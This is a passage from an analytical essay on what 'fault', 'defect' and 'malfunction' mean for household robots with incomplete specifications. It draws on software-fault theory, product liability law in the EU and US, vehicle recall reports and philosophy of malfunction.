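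**Too weak a specification.** Suppose instead that K correctly states that the hob is sometimes hot and that cloth on a hot hob can catch fire. R no longer follows, since S allows the robot to put a towel on a hot hob. The writers could change S to "move each thing to the nearest flat surface with room that is not hot". R would then follow only if K also stated that the heat sensor reads hot whenever the hob is hot, and that nobody switches the hob on later while the towel is still there. The sun makes the first of these assumptions false in case 3. A ban on putting cloth on the hob at any temperature would need neither assumption, provided the robot can recognise a hob.

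Checking a specification against the written requirements cannot reveal a requirement nobody wrote. Suppose the only written requirement is "the table is clear". R follows from S, so an engineer who checks this relation will find nothing wrong. To find the gap, someone has to ask the household what else it wants, and Easterbrook says nobody can know that this part of validation is complete. Bergstra's work on faults in specifications has the same limit. *Four Notions of Fault for Program Specifications* (2022) bases all four of its notions on the contrast between a technical specification and a requirements specification, and comparing the two will not help if neither mentions fire.

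The wording of S could also have hidden the problem. "Flat surface" covers a table, a shelf and a hob, although people use them very differently. The survey *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025) cites Zave and Jackson's warning that vague or abstract terms lead to misinterpretation. The phrase needs what the University of Waterloo glossary calls a designation, an informal description of what a term refers to in the environment. A writer who had to describe "flat surface" for a kitchen might well have noticed the problem with the hob.

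Investigators would need the maker's documents to choose between the three accounts, and even then the choice may depend partly on how the maker classified each condition. "The hob is off while the robot works" could be an assumption about kitchens, an instruction to the owner or something for the robot to check. The choice still matters, because it determines who has to act. If nobody recorded any assumptions, the most plausible account of case 4 is that the specification was too weak. The designers surely knew that hobs get hot and did not want fires, whether or not anyone had written that down, but they failed to turn what they knew into a rule.

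### Endlessly many omissions

Someone defending the specification could say that it omits endlessly many rules. If the fire in case 4 happened on a Tuesday, a rule against clearing tables on Tuesdays would have prevented it, as would a rule to soak every towel before moving it. The specification contains neither rule, but nobody calls these gaps faults. If "omission fault" means any absent rule that would have prevented the fire, there are far too many of them. If it means only the missing rule about hot surfaces, people seem to have picked that one because they know how the fire started.

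Part of the answer is that the candidate rules differ in ways that do not depend on hindsight. The Tuesday rule would not prevent the same fire on a Wednesday. Soaking the towels would prevent many fires but leave the owner with wet laundry. A rule against laying cloth on hot surfaces would prevent a whole class of fires on any day and still let the robot clear the table.

The other part is the word "should" in the definition of an omission. A missing rule counts as a fault if competent developers would have foreseen the need for it. The maker could test this before selling any robots by giving the specification to engineers who know kitchens and asking what is missing. If most of them mention hot surfaces, the developers could have found that gap. The engineers are unlikely to mention Tuesdays, so the lack of a rule about Tuesdays would not count as a fault. Most of the AI models that Chang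 and colleagues tested recognised dangerous household instructions when asked about them, which suggests that hazards of this sort are not hard to foresee once someone asks.

Common practice among developers is a less demanding standard. Dogramadzi and colleagues found published hazard analyses that left out unrelated objects in the robot's surroundings. If competence means following common practice, the people who wrote the specification in case 4 might have a good excuse. The reply therefore needs a standard based on what developers could have found with reasonable effort. People can disagree about how much effort is reasonable. The answer will also change as robots become more common, because after the first few fires of this kind, makers could no longer claim that hot hobs were hard to foresee.

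### Bergstra's four conceptions of a fault

Even for ordinary programs, computer scientists find faults harder to define than failures. Jaoua, Frias and Mili (2014), in *On Faults and Faulty Programs*, regard failure as well defined once there is a well-defined specification, but criticise the definition of a fault. Bergstra (2012), in *Four Conceptions of Instruction Sequence Faults*, notes that writers on software testing use the word constantly but hardly ever explain it, and he finds four competing conceptions. He considers only instruction sequences, which are simplified models of programs, that turn an input into an output without interacting with anything in between, whereas a household robot interacts with its surroundings all the time. He also warns that his conclusions may not carry over to real programs.

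In the mechanical conception, a fault is a small, replaceable part of a program that causes a failure. An engineer who suspects a fragment replaces it, reruns the failing case to confirm that the failure has gone, and repeats the earlier tests to check that nothing else has broken. Bergstra suggests that a fault should be no longer than about 5% of the program, though he admits such limits are arbitrary. If no local change works, he writes in *About Instruction Sequence Testing* (2012), the problem lies in the overall design and "can hardly be understood as a collection of faults".

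The program in case 4 would need only a small change, perhaps one extra check before the robot puts something down. But Bergstra measures failure against the specification, so there is no failure to repair. If the earlier tests were repeated, the repaired robot would fail any in which the nearest surface was a lit hob, because the old specification requires the robot to use the hob. Under this conception, the program has a fault only once someone corrects the specification, even though the program itself hasn't changed. Bergstra would say that the specification had a defect all along, by which he means a mismatch with "what was really intended, even when not specified".

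In the product authority conception, a fault is a fragment that a competent expert would reject, even if the expert does not expect it to cause a failure. The expert also judges which specifications deserve to be followed. This conception is close to the standard of what competent developers would have foreseen, and the placement rule in case 4 would probably count as faulty under it.

Engineers who prove programs correct mathematically may use "fault" more loosely, in what Bergstra calls the incorrectness substitute conception. When they say that a program has faults, they mean that it is incorrect, without pointing to any particular fragment. The program in case 4 has no faults in this sense, because an engineer could in principle prove that it satisfies its specification.

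The process authority conception belongs to experts on how engineers should work, who criticise bad practice on the grounds that they expect it to cause faults. Such an expert need not identify a faulty line in the program or the specification to object that the maker never tested the robot with the hob lit.

Bergstra thinks that people may reasonably move from one conception to another as their work changes, and that for many routine tasks all four will identify much the same faults. Case 4 is an exception, and two engineers who disagree about whether its missing rule is a fault may both be right, each in their own sense of the word.

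Bergstra also offers a way to limit hindsight. In *About Instruction Sequence Testing*, he suggests calling a program faulty if people are dissatisfied with it because of requirements that were available before anyone built it, and if they would rather change it than redesign it. He contrasts this with the year 2000 problem, in which old programs could not handle dates after 1999. Many of their designers had never meant them to last that long without major changes, but people used them for so many years that they came to expect more of them. Bergstra thinks it was unfair to the designers to call these programs faulty.

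This test depends on when the requirement arose, not on when people discovered the gap. The requirement behind the rule about hot surfaces was available to the designers from the start, whether or not they wrote it down, so it is reasonable to call the rule's absence a fault in the specification and a cause of the fire. The test is less helpful when it is unclear what rule the designers should have written, as in case 5.

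### What field records can show

Records of real robots can show how often a missing rule causes trouble only if they include a category for such causes. Three recent studies sorted problems in robots or their software, and none had a category for a wrong or missing specification.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) reports on a training run with 96 robots that were learning to pack phones. They made 9,834 attempts over most of a day. The researchers recorded 30 fault incidents on 22 robots. Of these incidents, 19 began with a computing or network problem, 9 with a hardware problem and 2 with a robot that was not ready, for example because it was switched off. The incidents took up 8.3 robot-hours, about 1.3% of the fleet's operating time.

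These incidents were interruptions, so a robot that packed a phone badly but kept working did not have a fault in this sense. Operators separately recorded each attempt as a success or a failure. In tests on two other robots, the control program failed in about 21% of trials before this stage of training and in just under 2% afterwards. If the training attempts went similarly, roughly 160 to 2,000 of them failed, compared with 30 fault incidents.

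The missing rule in case 4 could not have appeared among the incidents, because the robot never stopped working. The attempt might have been recorded as failed, but only if the operator counted a fire as a failure. The published test criteria list the required steps and particular mistakes, such as repeatedly failing to grasp an object. A robot that completed every step and scorched the workbench could have passed. Even a recorded failure would not have revealed the missing rule, because the label did not include a cause and a learned control program has no single line to correct.

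Sentry, a deep-sea research robot used by the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution, has a longer record. *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems* (Thierauf and Scheutz, 2026) analysed reports on dives 300 to 750, which cover about 5,400 hours. After each dive, the operators write a short account of the goals and what happened. Two language models read these accounts and answered fixed questions about them. The models agreed on 264 of 387 classifications, and the researchers settled the other 123 by hand.

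Thierauf and Scheutz counted any departure from the plan as a failure event, even if the robot recovered. Of the 445 dives they reviewed, 253 had no such event, 168 departed from the plan but achieved their main goals, and 24 ended early. This definition covers the fire in case 4, because nobody had planned it. But the models had to choose one of four causes: hardware, software, environment or human. Thierauf and Scheutz report that none of the four accounted for a majority, though their results table gives only the dives' outcomes.

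A faulty specification could fall under more than one of these answers. The software category includes code that runs as expected but produces a poor outcome, and the human error category includes people who specify a task or its limits incorrectly. The models could therefore have recorded the effects of a missing rule, but the totals don't show which cases those were.

On Dive 510, for example, the robot carried a methane sensor on a hook, and the sensor's uneven drag made the robot hard to control above 0.6 metres per second. It reached the planned depths, but its path wandered. Having found that they needed a speed limit, the operators decided to keep later surveys at or below 0.6 metres per second. An analyst could blame the sensor's mounting, the drag of the water, the control software or the people who planned the dive, but none of these explanations would identify the missing speed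 limit.

In *An Empirical Study of Interaction Bugs in ROS-based Software*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined repairs to software built with the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used open-source framework for building robots from separate components. They looked for bugs in how components interact with each other, with hardware or with the environment. From 1,402 closed bug reports across ten projects, they identified 364 interaction bugs and studied a random sample of 121. Of these, 83 arose between software components, 18 involved hardware and 20 involved the environment.

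The environmental bugs come closest to case 4. Nine concerned collision detection, including one in which the robot could hit obstacles because the software's calculations omitted their shapes. In another three, developers had not provided for unusual conditions, and they fixed the bugs by adding code to handle those conditions. So missing provisions do appear in these records after developers have supplied them in code.

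The way Chen and colleagues selected and analysed reports makes it hard to identify a missing specification as a cause. They included only closed reports that had a bug label and an available repair, and they looked for causes in the code. Suppose an owner reported that a robot had put a towel on a hot hob. If the developers replied that the robot had followed its specification and filed the report as a feature request, the study would have excluded it. If they accepted it as a bug and added a check for heat, the study would have recorded a fault in the code.

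Bergstra cites evidence that such misfiling may be common. After years of examining program faults, Munson, Nikora and Sherif concluded that the overwhelming majority of those recorded as code faults "are really design faults". If the same is true of robot software, the absence of specification faults from these three studies is weak evidence that they are rare.

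## Defect: falling short of the safety people may expect

Investigators of the fire in case 4 may never agree on whether the missing rule was a fault. The owner can still claim compensation from the maker. Under European product liability law, she has to prove that the robot was defective, but not that anyone was careless. Quality engineers use "defective" in a different sense.

### The engineering sense

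*Defect*, a glossary entry from the European Union Agency for Railways, reproduces the definition in ISO 9000, the international vocabulary of quality management. It defines a defect as an unmet requirement, or nonconformity, that relates to an intended or specified use. If a buyer orders a white table-clearing robot and receives a grey one, the colour is a nonconformity but hardly a defect, because the robot clears tables just as well. An arm too weak to lift a plate would be both, because lifting plates is part of the robot's intended use.

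ISO 9000 defines a requirement as a need or expectation that is stated, generally implied or obligatory, so a requirement need not be written down. Buyers take it for granted that a robot will not start fires, so the robots in cases 4 and 5 are defective in this sense even though their specifications permitted what they did. The maker has some influence over whether a robot counts as defective, because the provider's instructions can affect the intended use, according to a note in ERA's entry. If the maker had told owners in the manual to keep the robot out of the kitchen, it could argue that clearing a kitchen table was never an intended use.

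Another note in the entry warns that the difference between a defect and a nonconformity has "legal connotations", particularly for product liability. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, reproduces an older wording that also urges caution in using the word "defect". An engineer might write "defect" in a bug report about badly folded towels, meaning only that the robot missed a requirement. A lawyer could later present the report as an admission that the maker knew its product was unsafe.

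### The American tests

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law. Many courts follow the categories in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a summary of the law that the American Law Institute published in 1998.

A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, however careful the maker was. Case 1 is a standard example, because one battery cell left the factory with a thin layer. Case 2 is harder to classify. The program departs from the written design because it lacks a step that the specification required. But every robot of that model runs the same program, and the maker would probably argue that the program is part of the design. The owner would prefer to call it a manufacturing defect, because then she would not have to show that a better design was available. The robots in cases 4 and 5 match their intended design, so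 they have no manufacturing defect.

A design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product is not reasonably safe without it. Courts weigh the cost of the alternative against the harm it would prevent. Suppose a check for hot surfaces would cost $500,000 to develop and would prevent ten fires, each causing $200,000 of damage, across a fleet of 100,000 robots. The check would prevent $2 million of damage for a quarter of that sum, so the maker would struggle to justify leaving it out. The robot in case 4 already has a heat sensor, which would keep the cost down. In case 2, the alternative is the program the maker had specified.

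In case 5, the owner has to choose which alternative to propose. Limiting the planner to approved procedures would have prevented the fire but made the robot much less useful. A rule to keep a running heater a metre away from anything that can burn would hardly reduce its usefulness. The maker may answer that its designers did not foresee this action. But they let the robot move light objects and switch on appliances, so a court could well find that a heater in a dangerous place was foreseeable, even if this manoeuvre was not.

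A product can also be defective because its instructions or warnings are inadequate. The maker in case 4 could have told owners to switch the hob off before asking the robot to clear the table. An owner who knows that hobs get hot may still not know that her robot has no rule about them. But a warning might not protect the maker, because a safer design is preferable under the Restatement wherever the maker can reasonably adopt one. In case 2, the maker did not know about the forgotten step, so it could hardly have warned anyone about it.

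### The European test

Under *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a product is defective if it is less safe than "a person is entitled to expect" or than the law requires. The definition does not mention the maker's specification. None of the directive's seven defences covers a maker that merely followed its own specification, though one covers defects that result from obeying the law. Having the owner sign the specification would not protect the maker, because a contract cannot limit its liability to an injured person. A supplier that wrote the planner to the robot maker's instructions might escape liability if those instructions caused the defect, but the robot maker would remain liable.

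| Test | Case 2: forgotten step | Case 4: missing rule | Case 5: heater by the curtains |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 9000 | Defective | Defective, if implied requirements count | Defective, if implied requirements count |
| US manufacturing defect | Disputed | Not defective | Not defective |
| US design defect | Defective | Defective | Probably defective |
| US failure to warn | Probably not defective | Possibly defective | Possibly defective |
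| EU directive | Defective | Defective | Defective |

The European Union's directive treats software as a product in its own right and requires courts to consider how any ability to keep learning affects a product. Suppose the robot in case 5 left the factory with a planner that kept heaters in the middle of the floor, then learned over a winter that rooms warm faster with the heater by the window. A maker can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. It loses that defence if the defect is due to software within its control, which includes software it can update, or to its failure to supply an update needed for safety.

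The owner still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which may be difficult when the robot has burnt. Under the directive, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence once the owner shows that her claim is plausible. If the maker does not comply, the court presumes that the robot was defective. The court must also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the owner shows that a defect is likely. The maker may rebut either presumption. If the owner wins, she can recover the cost of the kitchen but not of the robot, because the directive excludes damage to the defective product itself.

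### When the directive applies

In May 2026 the European Union corrected the official text of the new directive, which now applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey of the member states, notes that the text originally said after 9 December. Without the correction, neither directive would have covered a robot first sold on 9 December, because the previous directive, from 1985, covers only products from before that date.

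Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. In about August, Reed Smith counted Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished. Twelve other states had draft legislation, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no visible progress. Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026), which covers central and south-eastern Europe, adds Slovakia to the finished group. In late November it still listed Austria, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Poland and Romania as unfinished. By then, at least four states had finished. The number may be higher, because Germany and the Netherlands had bills in parliament in the summer.

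An owner in a country that misses the deadline generally cannot rely on the directive against a private company, and may have to use the older national law. Bulgaria's draft would avoid this by applying the new rules retroactively. The delay probably matters little to whether the robots in cases 4 and 5 are defective, because the 1985 directive also refers to the safety a person is entitled to expect. The delay matters more for the new rules on evidence and updates.

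### Recalls of vehicles that did what they were built to do

In US recall documents, manufacturers have used the word "defect" for behaviour that no broken part caused. In Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037*, filed on 27 January 2022, the defect was a feature the company had deliberately programmed. The recall covered 53,822 cars with a trial version of its Full Self-Driving software. The "rolling stop" feature let a car pass through an all-way-stop junction at up to 5.6 mph without stopping. It worked only if seven conditions held, including that the car detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Under the cause of the defect, Tesla wrote that the feature "is designed to" let the car do this. Tesla estimated that 100% of the recalled cars had the defect, knew of no crashes, and disabled the feature as the remedy.

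The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), used similar wording in its acknowledgement, writing that the feature "may allow the vehicle to travel through an all-way stop intersection" without first stopping. In *Important Safety Recall*, a letter to owners, Tesla wrote that it "has decided that a defect, which relates to motor vehicle safety exists". Koopman and Widen (2024) point out in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that the rolling stop broke traffic laws. The designers therefore programmed something that an existing rule forbade, whereas in case 4 they left a rule out.

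A recall by the robotaxi company Waymo is closer to case 4. On 20 April 2026, one of its unoccupied cars came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, then drove on at reduced speed. The robot with the towel also carried on with its task after detecting the danger. Four days later, Waymo decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. It first restricted when and where the cars could drive, using weather controls and map changes, while it developed a permanent remedy.

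Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) has more in common with case 5. Filed on 10 December 2025, it covers 3,067 vehicles that could set off again while a school bus was still showing its flashing red lights or stop arm. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025, it released software that changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus calculated that they might be in its way, and the system "reasoned that it should proceed". The sensors remained "fully functional". Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations but no collisions. The new software no longer gives keeping out of the bus's way priority over staying stopped.

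The resemblance to case 5 is imperfect, because the planner in case 5 was probably right that the room would warm fastest with the heater at the window, whereas Waymo's cars seem to have misjudged whether they were blocking the bus. In another recall, of 3,871 vehicles, Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) also mixes explanations, attributing the entry of cars into motorway construction zones to wrong priorities "and/or" a failure to recognise the zones. NHTSA's summary, based on Waymo's report of 12 June 2026, gives neither explanation: "The software may allow the vehicle to enter a closed freeway construction zone".

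In the three Waymo reports, the field for the cause of the defect is blank, though the description of the school-bus defect includes an explanation. A company can evidently declare a defect by describing a behaviour and the danger it creates, without identifying a fault. The reports are limited evidence, because manufacturers write them and may agree to a recall to avoid a dispute with the regulator. Manufacturers also declare these defects under vehicle safety law, so a court hearing a compensation claim would have to reach its own verdict.

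### Defects nobody could have discovered

A maker can avoid liability for a defective product in the EU through the development-risk defence, by proving that "the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not make it possible to discover the defect. Under the new directive, this test covers the state of knowledge when the product went on sale or while the maker still controlled it.

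The defence could not cover case 4. In 1997, in *Commission v United Kingdom*, the European Court of Justice interpreted the same defence in the 1985 directive and held that "objective" knowledge means the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, whatever the usual practice in the industry. The maker therefore could not excuse the gap by showing that published hazard analyses, like those Dogramadzi and colleagues reviewed, often left out unrelated objects. Cooks knew that cloth burns on a hot hob long before household robots existed, and the maker could have found the gap by leaving a hob on in a test kitchen.

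In case 5, the maker would argue that the planner can choose among countless sequences of movements and that no known method could have checked them all. Whether this defence works depends on how the court describes the defect. Perhaps nobody could have predicted that the robot would push this heater against these curtains. But if the defect is that the planner doesn't account for the danger of running a heater next to things that burn, a few trials in a furnished room would probably have revealed it. The broader description seems the better reading, because the directive refers to discovering the defectiveness, which is easier than predicting a particular accident. The defence would better suit a new battery chemistry whose cells broke down through a reaction then unknown to chemists.

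A maker that can still update its robots remains in control of them, so once it learns of one fire, it will struggle to defend itself by arguing that the defect behind the next one was undiscoverable. Whether this defence is available also depends on the country. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it except for products of genetic engineering.

### Expectations about unfamiliar machines

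Critics may object that a test of expectations is too vague for a machine that hardly anyone has owned. People know roughly how safe a kettle should be because they have used kettles. The first buyers of a household robot may expect too much of it because of advertisements, or too little because they have seen videos of robots falling over. Designers then cannot tell what standard to meet, and two courts may decide the same case differently.

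California's courts let juries judge some designs by what ordinary consumers expect, but in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994) the state's Supreme Court limited that test to products whose everyday use gives people a basis for judging their safety. For other designs, the jury weighs risks against benefits, usually with help from experts. Either test could apply to a household robot that leaves a towel on the hob, depending on whether the jury has to judge the design of the robot's planner or only what the robot did with the towel.

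The European reply relies on the word "entitled". A court has to decide how much safety people may reasonably demand, not what buyers predicted. People can also have reasonable expectations about a result without any experience of the machine. They have long expected anyone who clears a table to keep the cloth off a hot hob, and they have no obvious reason to expect less of a robot. The directive also limits hindsight a little, since a product is not defective merely because a better product or update came later. If the maker adds a rule about hot surfaces after the fire, the new rule alone does not prove that the old robot was defective.

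This reply works for cases 4 and 5, but is weaker when safety is a matter of degree. Suppose a type of robot keeps cloth off hobs and heaters away from curtains, but still starts one fire a year per million homes. A court might compare it with a careful person, an average person or another robot, and the answers could differ. Waymo's safety board faced a similar choice before the school-bus recall. It reviewed how often human drivers pass school buses improperly, and recalled the software anyway.

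### A broad word

Of the older terms, "defect" is probably the easiest to apply when a specification is incomplete. Calling case 4 a failure requires deciding whose expectations define correct service, and calling the missing rule a fault requires judging what competent designers would have foreseen. The European test of defect also depends on expectations, but the law has a judge decide what they are, and a product can be defective even if it does exactly what its maker specified.

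"Defect" in this sense is imprecise. It covers the forgotten step in case 2, the missing rule in case 4 and the planner's choice in case 5, although each needs a different repair. Testers also cannot check a robot against "the safety that a person is entitled to expect" until someone turns the phrase into specific requirements, and these could also be incomplete.

Waymo's recalls show how hard it can be to correct a defect that consists of a behaviour. Its robotaxis had continued to pass stopped school buses (Wilson, 2026, *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*), and on 6 November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the recall remedy had worked (The Machine Record, *NHTSA opened a recall query*). Most of the reported incidents dated from after 17 November 2025, when Waymo had finished installing the new software. Later in November 2026, Waymo issued two more recalls (Sinkewicz, 2026,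 *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). One again concerned closed motorway lanes, five months after the construction-zone remedy. The other concerned cars that had not stayed stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Rivers puts the number of vehicles at 4,488.

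## Malfunction: when a thing does not do what it is for

The robot in case 4 cleared the table, which is what it was for, so "malfunction" seems the wrong word for the fire. But European law and international guidance both use the word to define accidents involving AI, and a maker that has to report the fire may need to decide whether the word applies. That depends on how "malfunction" is defined, and engineers alone use at least three definitions.

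### What engineers mean by it

Control engineers who follow IFAC define a malfunction as an intermittent irregularity in fulfilling a system's "desired function", such as the false reading in case 3. The definition does not specify whose desire counts. Case 4 may qualify if the desired function includes the owner's wish that the kitchen not burn, but not if it is only to clear the table.

Behrooz Parhami, a computer engineer, uses "malfunction" for one stage between a bad part and a bad result. In the approach that Randell's group developed, a component's failure is a fault in the larger system, so the same event can be called both a failure and a fault. In *From Defects to Failures*, Parhami finds this elegant but inconvenient, because engineers have to keep establishing which level they are discussing. He gives each of six levels its own word and illustrates them with a car's brakes.

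| Word | Level | Car brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | Component | A joint in the brake-fluid pipe is weak |
| Fault | Logic | The joint breaks |
| Error | Information | The fluid drops dangerously low |
| Malfunction | System | The driver presses the pedal and the pressure is too low |
| Degradation | Service | The brakes need more force or slow the car less |
| Failure | Result | The car does not stop when it needs to |

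A malfunction in this sense happens only when the thing is used. A parked car that has lost its brake fluid contains an error, but its brakes malfunction only when someone presses the pedal. A malfunction also need not end in failure, since the driver may have enough empty road to coast to a stop.

A system can also skip stages. According to Parhami, a design slip can start a newly built system in any of these states, and each state has its own kind of slip. An architectural slip produces a malfunctioning system, while a slip in analysing the requirements produces a degraded one, which is a stage further down the table. The missing rule in case 4 is a slip in analysing the requirements, so that robot could fail without first malfunctioning. For Parhami, a failed system can still be "working", because failure means only that it does not deliver what people expect.

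Parhami's draft textbook *Dependable Computing* quotes an account of a real omission of this kind. On 5 October 1960, the North American air defence system reported a massive Soviet missile attack with 99.9% certainty. A radar in Greenland had detected the rising moon, which nobody had considered when specifying how the system should act. The case differs from the towel on the hob in that the warning system existed to tell missiles from other things and did not do so, whereas the robot did clear the table.

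### A hazard that needs a malfunction

ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard, defines malfunctioning behaviour as "failure or unintended behavior of an item with respect to its design intent". This definition covers more than broken parts. The robot's behaviour in case 2 would qualify, because its designers intended it to switch the iron off.

In the definitions that Koopman and Widen reproduce, the standard's other safety terms depend on "malfunctioning behaviour". A hazard is a potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour. A hazardous event combines a hazard with a situation the vehicle may encounter. Severity, one of the two parts of risk, is an estimate of the harm to people in such an event, and safety is the absence of unreasonable risk. By these definitions, a vehicle that behaves exactly as its designers intended has no malfunctioning behaviour and therefore presents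 no hazard, so there is no hazardous event and no severity to estimate.

The standard counts only harm to people, so suppose the smoke in case 4 had injured a neighbour. An analyst applying these definitions would still have no hazard to record, because the robot put things on the nearest flat surface with room, as its designers intended. Koopman and Widen conclude that the standard implicitly assumes a system will be safe if it perfectly implements its design intent.

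Koopman and Widen note that design intent includes measures to reduce risk, but designers write such measures for the dangers they have identified, and in case 4 they had written none for hot surfaces. The standard's definition does cover the fire if "design intent" also includes everything the designers would have wanted had they thought of it, since nobody designs a robot to burn houses down. But analysts can then no longer look up the intent in the design documents. Even this broad reading would not cover Tesla's rolling stop, because the company had deliberately programmed it.

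ISO 26262 is meant to prevent harm from malfunctioning electronics, and a standard can reasonably deal with one source of harm and leave the rest to others. Its companion, ISO 21448, drops malfunction from the definition of a hazard. The danger is that a maker will analyse only malfunctions and conclude that the robot is safe.

### Where a function comes from

If a malfunction is a shortfall in function, identifying one requires knowing what the function is. In *On malfunctioning software*, Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014) trace malfunctions to gaps between the function a designer intends and the purpose a user has in mind. Karen Neander, whom they discuss, writes that a brake is a brake because of what it "was intended or designed to do". For parts of organisms, she looks to evolutionary history, so a heart functions properly when it can do what natural selection favoured hearts for doing.

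Use can also give a thing a function, but not every use does. If a telephone holding a door open slides, we would not call it a malfunctioning doorstop, because neither its designer nor common practice has made it a doorstop.

These accounts can assign different functions to a robot that its owner uses as a coat stand, but they assign the same one in case 4. The designers meant the robot to clear tables, and the owner used it for that. If the maker kept the placement rule because it had cleared tables well in trials, the rule's history also makes clearing tables its function. The robot cleared the table, so it fulfilled its function on all of these accounts, unless that function includes keeping the house from burning.

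### Dysfunction and misfunction

Floridi and colleagues avoid this difficulty by distinguishing two kinds of malfunction. An artefact dysfunctions when it performs its function less reliably or effectively than people can justifiably expect of its type. A cheap dart gun that often misses is not dysfunctional if every gun of that model misses as often. An artefact misfunctions when it can do its job but using it has an avoidable harmful side effect. One of their examples is a camera that takes good pictures but overheats and may burn the photographer.

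Floridi and colleagues give another example that closely resembles case 4, a gas oven that cooked food properly but scorched the floor underneath. No part had broken; the manufacturer had never fitted an adequate heat shield. They say that the oven misfunctioned as a type, meaning the whole model and not one faulty oven.

Floridi and colleagues say that a type misfunctions if using it typically produces a side effect, if the effect gives people a reason not to use it, and if a comparable type could in principle do the same job without the effect. The robot in case 4 easily meets the last two conditions. An owner who knew about the missing rule would hesitate to use the robot near a hob, and a robot that checked for heat would clear tables just as well. Whether it meets the first condition is slightly less clear, because the hob is seldom both hot and the nearest surface. But Floridi and colleagues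 also count an imaginary word processor that restarts only after one unusual combination of steps, so a side effect that occurs only in certain circumstances seems to be enough.

Case 5 also qualifies. The alternative only has to be comparable, and a heater in the middle of the floor still warms a room, even if the planner was right that the room would warm fastest with the heater at the window.

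The condition about alternatives excludes ordinary drawbacks. The philosopher Maarten Franssen proposed that a thing malfunctions if its features give someone who wants the result a reason not to use it. Floridi and colleagues object that exhaust fumes give people a reason not to drive, yet nobody says that a normal petrol car is malfunctioning. They would call its fumes a misfunction only if people could avoid them without extraordinary effort, and they expect attitudes to change as cleaner cars become available at similar cost. A robot's behaviour could likewise become a misfunction without changing if rival makers found a safer way to do the same job.

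Floridi and colleagues treat "without burning anyone" as a constraint on how the camera does its job, not as part of its function. Critics could object that this distinction is unnecessary because the function of a camera is to take pictures without burning anyone, so the overheating camera simply fails to perform its function. Floridi and colleagues reply that the list of harms to exclude is endless, so any description of a function would have to finish with "and so on".

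The IEC's vocabulary fits the critics' view, since its required functions include what an item must not do. The fire in case 4 can be judged unacceptable under either approach. Floridi and colleagues' approach has the advantage of recording that the table was clear, so investigators know to look for a missing safeguard rather than a reason the robot could not carry a towel.

### Whether identical copies can malfunction

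Floridi and colleagues then argue that software, unlike an oven, cannot dysfunction. A copy of a program would dysfunction only if it performed worse than people can justifiably expect of its type. But all copies share one design, so if one behaves worse than the others, the cause must be the hardware that runs it or another program, such as the compiler that translated it. They argue that a single copy cannot misfunction either, because every normal copy would have the same side effect. They accept that a whole type can misfunction, but only in a loose sense, and trace this to errors in design or specification.

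Floridi and colleagues give the example of a 2008 update to the online game *EVE Online*. The update used a file with the same name as one that the operating system needed to start up, and several thousand computers would not start. No normal copy of the update behaved any better, so they blame the design and do not describe the copies as misfunctioning.

This argument has an unwelcome consequence in Case 2. Every copy of the program lacks the forgotten step, so by this argument no copy dysfunctions. Floridi and colleagues accept results like this. If a programmer means to multiply two numbers but writes code that adds them, Floridi and colleagues judge each copy by whether it adds.

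This is the weakest step, because it makes the code its own standard. Floridi and colleagues' definition of dysfunction refers to what people can justifiably expect, and a specification can justify an expectation just as well as other copies can. The specification in case 2 required the robot to switch the iron off, so every copy performs worse than people had reason to expect. Similarly, Floridi and colleagues write that if every camera of one model took no pictures, one could call the model dysfunctional by comparison with cameras in general.

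The argument is more plausible for case 4. The program meets its specification and is identical to every other copy, so an investigator would waste time looking for something unusual in the burnt robot's software. The error is in the design that all the copies share.

In *Can’t Software Malfunction?* (2025), de Haas and Houkes challenge the argument's assumptions about software and the people who make it, including one they call "complete control". They note that blaming every non-hardware problem on design makes software engineers responsible for more than the makers of other artefacts are. Case 5 makes an assumption of complete control harder to defend, because the designers did not choose where the heater went. The planner they built searched for an answer and found one they had not listed.

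### Robots that change after sale

Suppose the maker responds to the fire in case 4 by sending out a rule about hot surfaces, and one robot misses the update because its owner has disconnected it from the internet. The updated robots now keep towels off hot hobs, but this one does not. Floridi and colleagues point out that two versions of a program can differ so much in design that they are no longer instances of the same algorithm. If the new rule changes the design that much, the robot without it is a normal example of the old type. It misfunctions only in the way the whole type did before the fire, though a safer alternative is now on the market.

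Learning is a greater problem for their argument. Suppose 1,000 robots leave the factory with identical planners, which then learn from the homes they work in. After a winter, one robot has learned to push heaters against curtains, though its hardware is sound. If the robots' software still belongs to one type, one copy now performs worse than the rest because of what it learned, which the argument rules out.

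Floridi and colleagues could answer that learning has turned each robot's software into a type of its own. No robot would then have identical copies to serve as a standard, and people would have to judge it by what they expect of household robots in general. That is sensible, but it drops the comparison between copies that the argument relies on.

### Malfunctions in public rules on AI

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. The Act defines a serious incident as an "incident or malfunctioning" of an AI system that directly or indirectly causes any of several listed harms, including serious harm to property. When the European Commission published draft guidance in September 2025, it expected these rules to apply from August 2026. They would cover a household robot only if it counted as high-risk.

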